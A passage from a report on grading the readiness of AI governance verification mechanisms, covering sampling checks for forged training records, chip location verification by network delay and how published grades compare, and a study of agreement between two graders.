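- **Every check of a forged segment finds the forgery.** If a check succeeds only half the time, the chance of catching the developer falls from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.
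- **Honest segments always pass.** If one in a thousand fails because of a hardware fault, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of honest runs. To keep that figure below 1%, fewer than one honest segment in about 30,000 may fail.
- **The record is complete.** Sampling cannot find a training run that the developer never recorded.
- **The developer has to forge at least 1% of the segments to gain anything.**

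The last assumption is the most doubtful for training. Suppose a developer trains a model honestly for a while, secretly trains it on forbidden data, and then returns to honest training. If the record leaves out the secret training, it needs only one false segment, where the weights jump from the last honest state to the secretly altered one. Every later segment starts from weights the developer really had, so it would pass a check. In a record of 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would find the false one only 0.3% of the time.

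Jia and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the segments with the largest weight changes instead of choosing them all at random. A forger can respond by spreading a large change over many segments, which makes each change smaller but also leaves more forged segments for random checks to find. A sensible target for training attestation would probably require both kinds of check.

The system's detection rate is also uncertain. Suppose hired attackers plant 20 forged segments and the system detects all of them. A system that detects only 86% of forgeries would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. At that rate, 300 checks would have a 92.5% chance of catching a developer who forges 1% of the segments. To meet a 95% target, the project would need about 350 checks, or more trials to show that 300 checks are enough. Even then, the results would apply only to the kinds of forgery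 those attackers tried.

NASA's readiness level definitions and GAO's evidence list refer to a system's requirements, but somebody else has to set them. Two projects could both reach level 6 even if one had to catch 1% forgery with 95% confidence and the other had to catch only 10% forgery with 50% confidence. The second project would need only seven checks, and its device could be almost useless against someone who cheats carefully.

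Cankaya suggests a way to choose the target detection rate, drawn from work by Aumann and Lindell on adversaries who want to avoid exposure. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. For example, if a state would lose one and a half times its expected gain by getting caught, the verifier needs a detection rate above two-thirds. At 1% forgery, this takes about 110 checks. But nobody knows these losses precisely, and a state that expects to win a decisive advantage may accept a very high chance of exposure. Choosing the target is partly a political judgement, so a grade should state the target next to the level.

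### Common errors

A common error is to count a demonstration as a system test. A demonstration shows that something can work under conditions chosen by the people who built it. Cankaya's software for Qwen3 4B shows that exact recomputation is possible, but not that a tap would capture the right data, that the sealed room would keep it secret, or that a dishonest developer would fail to cheat. A grader who gave the whole system the level of its recomputation software would rate it at least one level too high.

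A detailed paper design is also easy to mistake for a prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their proposal with four existing systems in a table. The proposal's column, labelled "Target", includes full training runs, native chip arithmetic and models of 100 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, which makes it look far ahead of the others. They explain that they have not yet measured these values, but another author who copied the table without the explanation would present goals as achievements. A hurried reader could also take "is possible" in the paper's title to mean that somebody has done it.

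The third error is to treat a vendor's claim as a result. GAO warns that contractors can be too optimistic about their own technology, especially before they win a contract. Further testing can also lower a rating. In one US satellite programme, a critical technology turned out to be less mature than people had thought when the contractor tested it more thoroughly.

Amodo accurately describes the pilot as something it is creating. If other authors shorten this to "Amodo's pilot on H200s", a grader who reads them may assume that the pilot has taken place. GAO's rule that a report must cite its evidence by chapter or page would prevent most such mistakes, because a grader cannot cite test results for a rack that is still under construction.

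## Comparing different authors' grades, with chip location verification as the case

At least five sets of authors have published a verdict on chip location verification, which makes it a good test of whether different authors' grades are comparable. The verdicts appear to conflict. One report calls the method feasible and cheap, while another paper puts location tracking among the mechanisms that lack even a working prototype. Whether the authors really disagree depends on what each of them was judging.

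### From a delay to a distance

The timing method uses the delay in a chip's reply to a landmark server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server. If the signal travels over fibre, a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds for any signal has to allow 1,500 kilometres.

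Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, applies the fibre limit to real delays between cities. Suppose a Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a one-way message takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka and cannot plausibly be in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka, so a regulator cannot rule out China and has reason to investigate.

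The margin in the Tokyo case is thin, because the nearest part of China is only about 960 kilometres from Osaka. If the limit for the same chip were calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, it would be 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS expects honest owners to fail quite often under the vacuum limit, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this owner, but every extra landmark costs money.

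More honest owners pass under the fibre limit, and a smuggler would find it hard to beat. A signal would take 6.8 milliseconds one way through even a perfectly straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka, too long for a smuggled chip to appear to be in Tokyo. A radio or laser link could in theory take about 4.5 milliseconds, but switching between fibre and radio at each end would add to that.

Some designs replace the physical limit with one based on measurements. An unsigned design document that builds on the 2024 report, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks send each other timed messages to learn how far a message usually gets in a given time. The verifier then uses a curve that covers about 95% of those measurements. This gives a smaller search area, but leaves the method vulnerable to an owner with a fast private line. Telecoms companies rent out such lines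 as dark fibre, which is spare cable. IAPS estimates that one strand between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. IAPS also lists dark fibre as a threat to the simple fibre limit, but that seems wrong, since no signal in fibre can travel faster than light does in fibre.

### The published verdicts

IAPS concludes that timing software for existing chips "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" in the near future. This conclusion applies best to showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS treats the broader task of locating any chip anywhere as a separate problem with several unresolved issues. It also expects sophisticated opponents to evade the location check sometimes, and compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful although it misses some spam.

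Also in 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed location verification among the research questions in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a device fitted next to the chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded "hardware-enabled location tracking" Low. In April 2026, Ansari rated software and tamper-resistant hardware separately.

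| Author and date | Wording | Object | Assumed adversary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | Feasible and relatively cheap in the near future | Timing software on existing chips | Mainly smugglers who want to avoid getting caught | Delays between cities, research on locating internet servers, security features already in chips |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Open problem | Location verification in general | No particular one | A survey of research |
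| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | One to two years of development, then a year of production | A device next to the chip | States bound by an agreement | The authors' estimate |
| Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | Low | Secure hardware features, with FlexHEG as the example | None named, but the purpose is to enforce a halt to dangerous AI | A preliminary judgement that cites the IAPS report |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Near-term (TRL 4–6) | Software timing | None named for this rating | The IAPS report |
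| Ansari, April 2026 | Requires R&D (TRL 2–3) | Timing built into tamper-resistant hardware | An owner who tampers with the chip | Designs such as FlexHEG |

The authors are less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Aarne co-wrote both the IAPS report and the main FlexHEG report, and Scher co-wrote both the 2024 time estimate and the 2025 grade. Ansari's entry on location takes its judgment of software, cost figure and number of landmarks from the IAPS report.

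### What exists in late 2026

In the second half of 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration of the timing method on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's servers, suggesting that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. The article gives no distances or error rates and mentions no attempt to deceive the system. It is still reasonable evidence of level 4, because a real chip and real landmarks worked together.

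NVIDIA was developing its own version by the end of that year. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with the company's servers. NVIDIA had shown the feature privately but not released it, and customers would be able to choose whether to install it.

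The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on each server sends readings such as temperature and power use to NVIDIA's cloud. The service also uses attestation to check the chips' firmware, daily or on demand. NVIDIA says in its launch post that customers can view their chips by zone, such as a group of servers enrolled in the same physical location. The post does not describe a timing test. If the location comes only from enrolment, the service shows where the customer claims the chips are.

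Later reports are not much clearer. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, lists network delay among the readings each chip signs. A timing test could use that reading, but NVIDIA's launch post does not confirm that the service collects it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA has not explained how it will check locations during audits. For now, a grader should rely on NVIDIA's own description and not assume that the product includes the feature from the private demonstrations.

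The attestation checks also work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so they exclude the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* mentions a $160 million operation that smuggled those two chips. The H100 can sign reports about itself, as its use in confidential computing shows, so the limitation is in the service rather than the chip.

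Fleet Intelligence has nevertheless spread quickly. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, but that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported NVIDIA's announcement on 30 November that it would require the service for all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service already monitors more than 100,000 chips. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there.

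TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the service prevents diversion. A smuggler who buys chips through a shell company has no reason to install the software. A regulator would notice the missing chips only by comparing the service's records with a list of every chip sold. IAPS recommends a central registry partly for this reason.

Fleet Intelligence's level therefore depends on what it is used for. It is at level 9 for monitoring the health of a company's own chips. It may also be near the top of the scale for helping a willing customer show an inspector what is installed and where, although the inspector would still need evidence of location besides the customer's word. For catching a customer who lies about location, NVIDIA's description supports no higher level than the H100 demonstration does.

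Other firms offer similar services. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises location checks for AI chips based on network delays. This sales page is good evidence that a commercial product exists, but not that it would catch a smuggler.

An owner with physical access to a chip might also extract the key that identifies it, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. The chip could then run in Shanghai while an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur answered with the chip's key. Every measured delay would be correct for Kuala Lumpur, and more landmarks would only locate the wrong machine more precisely. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, which is reasonable evidence that the fingerprint has reached level 3.

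A weaker version of this attack may not require opening the chip. According to the unsigned design document, most AI chips cannot run the location check themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it. The designers must ensure that the processor passes on only messages the AI chip has signed. If the processor could sign messages itself, the owner could move the AI chip and leave the processor behind.

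### Sorting the disagreements by cause

When two authors give different verdicts, we can look for the cause by asking five questions in order:

1. **Are they grading the same object?** If one means software and the other means a new device, both can be right.
2. **Do they assume the same adversary?** GPS is a mature product that can be accurate to within a few metres, but researchers have built equipment that fakes its signals for about $200. It could get a very high grade for a cooperative owner and a very low one for a smuggler.
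3. **Is their evidence from the same time?** The date that matters is the date of the evidence, which may be much earlier than the date of publication.
4. **Do their words mean the same thing?** We can test this by applying one author's definitions to the other author's facts.
5. **Do they judge the same facts differently?** Only a difference that survives the first four questions is a real disagreement about readiness.

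The largest apparent conflict is between IAPS's "feasible" and Barnett and colleagues' Low. The grades differ mainly because they were given to different things. IAPS was judging software for existing chips, while Barnett and colleagues give FlexHEG as their example. But Barnett and colleagues also cite the IAPS report, and the part of an H100 that stores its key could count as a secure hardware feature, so their grade may also cover the software IAPS judged.

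Even if it does, the two assessments are compatible. A grade of Low means that a mechanism lacks a functional prototype, and IAPS claimed only that one would be feasible to build, not that one existed in 2024. Since the H100 demonstration, the software method should be graded Medium under Barnett and colleagues' definitions.

Ansari's near-term rating for software mostly repeats the IAPS verdict. The rating is dated April 2026, but its evidence is from 2024. His entry does not mention the H100 demonstration or NVIDIA's software, although press reports had described both by the end of 2025. A reader who saw the two verdicts, dated two years apart, might wrongly conclude that a second expert had checked the first verdict and that nothing had changed in between.

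Ansari's two ratings also show how to handle sources that assess different things. He split location tracking into two variants, which was better than applying his conservative rule to IAPS and Barnett and colleagues as though they disagreed about one mechanism. He would then have had to rate all location tracking "requires R&D", which would have hidden the progress on software.

The time estimates also differ mainly because they cover different work. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that location verification could take as little as six months to introduce. James Petrie, who led the FlexHEG proposal, told the magazine that NVIDIA's chips already contain the necessary key. Critics reply that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Both estimates can be right, because the first is for a software update and the second is for new hardware. Scher and Thiergart's figures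 also add up to two or three years, but they are for a separate device, so the match is a coincidence.

The same check resolves an apparent conflict with the trade press. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* refers to "mature methods" that can show where a chip is shipped. This is consistent with a Low grade because Barnett and colleagues grade shipment tracking separately, as High.

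The cost estimates are harder to reconcile. In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, with several dozen landmarks at most. Forty servers at the top of its price range would cost $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with that estimate. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

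The later network may have landmarks close to every major data centre, instead of just enough to rule out restricted countries. That could explain why it needs more servers, but probably not why each one costs about four to twelve times as much per year to run. The same institute seems to have changed its judgement about that running cost. Even the higher figure is small for a government, so the change barely weakens the verdict that the method is relatively cheap.

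Transformer also puts the cost of the firmware update alone at under $1 million. If that is the 2024 figure, it originally covered the whole system, so adding the later server costs to it would count the servers twice.

Opinions about the security of the keys differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. The IAPS report assumes that a chip can keep its key secret and leaves the question to other research, whereas Tee and Happel start from the possibility that it cannot. The two assumptions imply different adversaries, since extracting a key from a chip takes far more skill than delaying its messages. Nobody can know how much more until someone makes a serious attempt to extract a key from the chips in question, and the answer strongly affects whether a smuggling ring could afford to do it.

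### Regrading the verdicts under one definition

To see how much disagreement remains, we can grade every verdict in the same way. The object is a complete way of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, including the chip's key, the software or device that answers, the landmarks, and the rule that turns delays into a decision. The levels are NASA's, which for this object mean:

- **Level 2:** a written design.
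- **Level 3:** measurements that support the critical function.
- **Level 4:** a real chip and real landmarks working together.
- **Level 5:** the same system tested against hired attackers who try to pass off a chip in the wrong country.

Each verdict gets two readiness levels. The first assumes an owner who may delay messages, rent private lines and change the server's software, but leaves the chip sealed. The second assumes an owner willing to open the chip and copy its key. As with enclaves, resisting that second owner is part of the critical function, so level 3 would require experiments on key extraction. Both levels are based on the evidence that was public at the time of the verdict, even if the author did not cite it.

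| Verdict | Chip stays sealed | Owner opens the chip | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | 3 | 2 | Measured delays support the distance limit, but they came from servers and not AI chips |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2 | The same facts as for IAPS |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | 2 | 2 | The device was a proposal |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 2 | FlexHEG's location check was a design |
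| Ansari, software, 2026 | 4 | 2 | The H100 demonstration |
| Ansari, hardware, 2026 | 2 | 2 | Still a design |

The original verdicts ranged from "feasible" to a finding that no prototype existed, and Ansari's numbers alone ran from 2 to 6. After regrading, the levels run from 2 to 4. For a sealed chip, all the proposals for new hardware are at level 2, while software timing rises from 3 to 4 because of the demonstration. The remaining variation in that column therefore comes entirely from differences in what was graded and when. If the owner opens the chip, every verdict is level 2.

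Ansari's band for software is levels 4 to 6, but the evidence does not support 5 or 6. The band does not show which level he meant, so we cannot tell whether he would disagree with a 4.

The authors may agree less than the table suggests, because applying one definition in one way tends to give consistent grades. The table shows that the facts they relied on are compatible, but they might not accept its levels. A strict grader could refuse to count the H100 demonstration until somebody publishes its results, and would leave the software at level 3. A lenient grader might count NVIDIA's private demonstrations as tests in a relevant environment and choose level 5. The strict grade is easier to defend, because level 5 on this definition requires testing against an attacker.

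A useful test for level 5 would not be hard to design. Testers could place some chips at their declared sites and others several hundred kilometres away across a border, and pay a team to make the second group appear correctly placed. They would report how many misplaced chips passed and how many correctly placed ones failed. Both numbers are necessary because a verifier that failed every chip would also catch every misplaced one.

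Published accuracy figures cannot replace this test. The unsigned design document cites research that located internet servers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks, but says the accuracy for chips still needs testing. Attacks can also cause much larger errors. In experiments by Gill and colleagues, cited by IAPS, added delays moved a server's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Those attacks worked against methods that estimate a position. A method that only sets a maximum distance is safer against them, because adding delay cannot make a chip seem closer to a landmark.

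### Which comparisons are sound

Barnett and colleagues' grade of "Low" and Ansari's grade of "requires R&D" are comparable. Both apply to secure hardware that would resist tampering by its owner, both mean that no working prototype exists, and they appeared nine months apart. A policymaker can reasonably conclude that this version of chip location verification was still at the design stage in early 2026.

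Comparing the software method in 2024 with the same method after the H100 demonstration is also sound, as long as the adversary stays the same. The rise from level 3 to level 4 is real progress. But comparing Barnett and colleagues' Low from 2025 with Ansari's near-term rating for software in 2026 would make the technology seem to have advanced by a whole band in nine months, when most of the difference arises because they rated different things.

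IAPS's verdict and Ansari's software rating are about the same object, so they can be compared, but they should not count as two independent assessments. If the 2024 report made a mistake about the landmarks, for example, Ansari's rating would contain the same mistake.

"Open problem" should not be converted into a grade, because researchers can keep working on a problem long after products that partly solve it are in daily use, as they have with spam filtering. Reuel and colleagues' listing is a good reason to expect unanswered questions about location verification, but it is consistent with almost any level on NASA's scale.

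Estimates in years don't convert into levels either, because they predict how much work is left. A firmware update that nobody has started may be six months from release, while a tamper-resistant device with a good prototype may still be three years away. The update would rank ahead of the device by time but behind it by level.

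## Measuring agreement between graders

To measure how often graders agree, at least two people have to grade the same mechanisms without seeing each other's answers. Among the authors who grade AI governance mechanisms, only Ansari seems to have tried this, in his September 2026 paper. Comparing published verdicts can explain why two authors differ, but it can't show how often two people would give the same mechanism the same grade.

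### A second opinion on seven mechanisms

Ansari drew seven of his twenty mechanisms at random and asked Muhammad Babar Imtiaz, an engineer at the Technological University of the Shannon in Ireland, to regrade them. Imtiaz had taken no part in the paper and came from outside the field. Ansari chose an outsider to test whether the descriptions of the mechanisms were enough for someone else to reach the same grade.

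Imtiaz received a brief on 19 June 2026. It contained the four bands (1 is the most ready), the conservative rule, one worked example, and a description of each mechanism with some academic and commercial background. It left out the paper and Ansari's grades for the seven mechanisms. The next day, Ansari sealed his grades, along with notes on where he expected Imtiaz to differ. Imtiaz submitted his grades on 23 June.

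| Mechanism | Ansari | Imtiaz |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation of a model's use | 2 | 2 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's use | 3 | 3 |
| Signatures on a model's use of tools | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Counting reasoning tokens and cached text | 1 | 1 |
| Output filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Rate limits | 1 | 1 |

Ansari and Imtiaz agreed on five mechanisms, and Imtiaz rated the other two one step lower. Both disagreements were about what to grade. Ansari rated signatures on tool use as deployable because two of his four vendors already had the signing technology in production. Imtiaz graded the complete mechanism, which would link each use of a tool, its inputs and the model's reasoning in one verifiable record, and few people have that yet.

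The other dispute was similar. Three of the four vendors show customers some version of a model's reasoning, which was enough for Ansari. Imtiaz doubted that showing the reasoning could be separated from whether it reflects what the model computed. Ansari had anticipated both objections in his sealed notes, so he could probably have prevented the disagreements by defining the two mechanisms more narrowly in the brief.

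The brief required the more conservative grade only when the two graders were more than one step apart, so Ansari's grades stood. That rule favours the original grader, since most disagreements on a four-step scale are likely to be one step. Imtiaz lowered two of the five deployable grades he checked, so using the more conservative grade in every case would have reduced Ansari's total of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. If Imtiaz had checked all fifteen and lowered them at the same rate, nine would remain, though five mechanisms are a weak basis for that estimate.

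### Agreement beyond chance

The two men agreed on 71% of the mechanisms, but they would have agreed on some of them by luck. If two graders both call nearly everything deployable, they will often match even if neither has read the evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate we would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

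To work out *p*ₑ, we keep each grader's totals but imagine that he assigned the grades to the mechanisms at random. Ansari gave five 1s, one 2 and one 3. Imtiaz gave three 1s, three 2s and one 3. There are 49 ways to pair one of Ansari's grades with one of Imtiaz's:

- 19 pairs match (15 pairs of 1s, three pairs of 2s and one pair of 3s).
- 22 pairs are one step apart.
- 8 pairs are two steps apart.

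Chance agreement is therefore 19/49, or about 0.39, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.53.

This version treats every disagreement as equally serious. Ansari's main figure uses quadratic weighting, which squares the number of steps between two grades, so that a one-step gap counts as 1 and a two-step gap as 4. The observed disagreement is two one-step gaps over seven mechanisms, or 2/7. By chance it would be (22 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 49, or 54/49. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these two numbers:

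1 − (2/7) / (54/49) ≈ 0.74

On a commonly used set of labels, 0.74 is "substantial" agreement and 0.53 is "moderate". Ansari reports both numbers. He had committed to quadratic weighting in the brief, before he could know which would look better.

Quadratic weighting is still questionable here because it treats every one-step gap as equally serious, although the scale is only ordinal. For a legislator, the most important step is probably the one between "currently deployable" and "near-term", which is where both disagreements occurred. If we reduce the grades to "deployable" and "not deployable", the graders still agree on five of the seven, but chance agreement rises to 23/49 and kappa falls to 0.46.

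### How much seven mechanisms can show

With so few mechanisms, changing one grade can change kappa substantially. If Imtiaz had also given rate limits a 2, weighted kappa would have been 0.62. If he had instead given zero-knowledge proofs a 2, it would have been 0.46. If he had given those proofs a 4, it would have risen slightly, to 0.75, despite the extra disagreement. His grades would have been more spread out, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

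The two graders agreed on five of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. At the 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with agreement on 8 to 18 mechanisms if both had graded all twenty. Ansari acknowledges that the estimate is fragile and treats it as supporting his grades without proving them.

The sample also happened to miss the grades that are hardest to reconcile with his definitions, including those for the certificates for each output and the power meter for each request. The power meter is his only speculative mechanism, so the check provides no evidence about whether two graders would use the lowest band in the same way.

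### Graders with different scales and sources

Imtiaz worked at a different university from Ansari, but he used Ansari's scale and summary of the evidence. The kappa therefore measures how consistently two people applied one set of definitions to one set of descriptions. If the summary had described a product wrongly, both could have given it the same wrong grade. Two authors who publish separately also have to find their own evidence and decide what counts, and many of the differences over chip location arose in those steps.

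*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared how two separate teams used the same tool to rate the risk of bias in trials of physical therapy. The external reviewers had practised together on ten other trials and met regularly to keep their ratings consistent, but their ratings still agreed poorly with those of the Cochrane reviewers. Readiness grades may agree more or less closely than these ratings did, but agreement within one project is not enough to assume agreement between projects.

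The second rater also didn't check Ansari's 240 ratings of mechanisms against adversaries, including the hard-to-accept ratings for enclaves. The April paper on hardware had no second rater, and Ansari lists the lack of an independent review among its limitations. The September kappa can't be used to judge the reliability of the April ratings, because the mechanisms are different and he had rewritten the definitions of the bands.

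### Why agreement in print may not be independent

Graders' published grades can agree because the graders read the same few reports. In the April paper, Ansari cites Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG report in his entries for six of the eight mechanisms in the "requires R&D" band. A report on hardware-enabled mechanisms from RAND, a US research organisation, appears in five entries across the taxonomy. Barnett and colleagues' grades appear in the entries for on-chip metering, physical inspection and the chip supply chain.

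The reports also share authors. Petrie worked on both FlexHEG and the main design for off-switches inside a chip. Aarne co-wrote the reports on FlexHEG and location, as well as the estimate of how long on-chip mechanisms would take to develop. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and these may well be the best sources available, but a mistake in one can easily end up in several grades.

Graders who share a source agree more often, but their grades are no more likely to be right. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a prototype works. Two graders who rely on the report will always agree, and both will be wrong 10% of the time. If they instead investigate the prototype separately, each with the same 10% chance of error, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases, and they will disagree in about 18%, when only one of them is wrong.

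For example, Ansari relied on the FlexHEG report for the outdated claim that enclaves could protect only one GPU at a time. A second grader who used the same report would probably have agreed with him, and their agreement would have made the claim look better supported than it was.

A reader can check for this by tracing each grade back to its evidence, such as a test, a product manual or a calculation. If two grades are based on the same test, they are two readings of one result. Comparing them is still useful for seeing whether the authors interpret the result the same way, but it doesn't make the result more reliable.

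### How consistently engineers assign levels

Engineers have used readiness levels for decades and still report difficulty applying them consistently. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) draws on interviews with 19 people about how they use the scale. Most worked at one of seven organisations, including NASA, Raytheon, BP and Google. The interviews revealed fifteen difficulties, two of which concern consistency: assessors judge subjectively, and the definitions are imprecise.

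A manager at the tractor maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will inevitably give it a higher level than everyone else. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers came to meetings with different interpretations of the same definition, so one asked for a physical test while another thought a simulation was enough. Divisions of the engineering company Alstom used at least three versions of the scale. Olechowski and colleagues also point out that the person who knows a technology best is often the one developing it, who has reasons to be optimistic. The same problem seems just as likely in AI governance, where designers of a mechanism often write about its feasibility.

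These interviews show how disagreements arise, but not how common they are. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) followed up by asking which of the fifteen difficulties matter most. The survey recruited mainly through an international society of systems engineers and received 167 usable responses. For the ranking, 113 people chose the most and least critical difficulties in each of fifteen sets of five.

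Imprecise definitions ranked sixth among the difficulties in the survey and subjectivity ninth, well behind problems with integrating the parts of a system. Respondents were divided about subjectivity, choosing it as the most critical difficulty 123 times and the least critical 106 times. Tomaschek and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the middle ranks, where the scores were close. The survey also measured what users worry about, and a team whose members never grade separately may not notice that they would disagree.

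Neither study had people grade the same technologies and then compared their grades. Townes (2025), in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, found no indication that anyone had established the validity and reliability of NASA's scale. He developed a more general version for university inventions and ran a pilot to see whether raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. He intended the pilot to test the method for a larger study, and he considers the scale promising but in need of improvement.

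For this check, Ansari published the grades, the procedure and the reasons for each disagreement, which is a modest step beyond what most users of readiness levels seem to do.

### A study that would answer the question

A better study would need more mechanisms, more graders and a way to separate the effects of the evidence from those of the scale. The 95% margin of error around Ansari's unweighted kappa is about ±0.55 by a standard approximation, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to perfect agreement. With 40 mechanisms and the same pattern of grades, the margin would be about ±0.23. Several graders for each mechanism would narrow it further.

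Eighteen graders in three groups of six would be a reasonable number:

| Group | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | A common file for each mechanism | NASA's nine levels |
| B | The same files | Ansari's four bands from April |
| C | Whatever each grader finds | NASA's nine levels |

Each person would grade 20 of the 40 mechanisms, so three people in every group would grade each mechanism. At two hours per mechanism, this would take each grader about a week. Every group should include chip or security engineers, people experienced in formal readiness assessment, and AI policy researchers, all from different institutions. Nobody should grade a mechanism they helped design or have already published a grade for.

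All three groups would receive the same statement of what to grade, what it has to do and which adversary it must resist. Some of the 40 entries should be the same device facing different adversaries, such as an enclave used by a cloud customer and the same enclave used to verify a treaty. A few should be technologies from other fields that have well-documented readiness levels, because graders can agree and still misapply the scale.

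The files for groups A and B should contain original test reports, dated product manuals and published attacks, with all earlier grades removed. Two people who are not graders should compile the files. The designers of each mechanism could point out missing documents but should not be allowed to argue for a level.

Before the main study, the graders should practise on a few extra mechanisms and discuss the results. A useful rule for this stage comes from *Use and application of implementation science theories, models, and frameworks*, a plan for a review of health research, which requires reviewers to clarify their guidance and practise again before they continue if kappa is below 0.60. In the main study, graders should work alone and cite the page on which they based each level. Regrading five mechanisms three months later would show how often graders change their own grades.

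Cohen's kappa compares only two graders, so the analysis could use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of graders, does not require every grader to grade every mechanism, and has a version for ordinal scales. The researchers should choose the measure in advance, publish every grade, and report separately how often graders agreed on whether a mechanism had reached level 7, since a single average could hide disagreement at that boundary.

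If group A agreed closely and group C did not, most of the disagreement would come from the search for evidence, and shared files would help more than a new scale. If even group A's graders disagreed with each other, the definitions would need work. To compare A with B, the researchers would convert A's levels into Ansari's bands using his own TRL ranges. If B consistently placed a mechanism in a higher band than A did from the same file, that would show that the wording of the bands had raised the grade.

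## Drawing conclusions about time, cost and policy from a grade

Even if every grader agrees that a mechanism is at level 4, a legislator will want to know how soon it could be ready, what it will cost, and whether to require it now. NASA's levels describe tests that a technology has already passed, so a forecast needs further evidence. Most of that evidence comes from weapons and spacecraft.

### How programmes with immature technology turned out

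GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) compared weapons programmes with commercial products and concluded that the maturity of the technology at the start was an important determinant of success. Four of its cases illustrate this.

| Programme | Levels of its key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an army helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
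| BAT, a guided anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702, a commercial satellite by Hughes | 6 | None | None |
| A Jaguar car, by Ford | 8 | None | None |

A delay of 120% means that a programme planned for ten years would take 22. Both late programmes were weapons and both on-time ones were commercial products, so the customer or the ambition of the design may explain part of the difference. The BAT also began with less mature technology than the Comanche but overran by less, so these cases don't provide a way to predict the length of a delay from a readiness level.

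In 1999, GAO recommended that technologies reach level 7 before a major weapons programme passes Milestone B, when the Department of Defense commits to developing the product. Sullivan (2007), a GAO director, repeated the advice in a briefing.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, looked for the same relationship in data from past space programmes. They compared each programme's delay, as a share of its original schedule, with the spacecraft's average readiness level, and found that less mature spacecraft tended to slip more. Averaging is a weakness because it can hide a single immature part that delays the whole spacecraft. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, later examined several of their claims about readiness, schedule risk and how to model them.

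The direction of the effect is believable, since a team that has not yet built something can't know what will go wrong. But the percentages probably don't carry over to AI governance, because they measure delay in programmes that already had a budget, a team and a schedule. Many of the mechanisms in Ansari's and Barnett and colleagues' lists have none of these, so they can stay at level 2 for decades without that counting as delay.

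### Why one step takes weeks and another takes years

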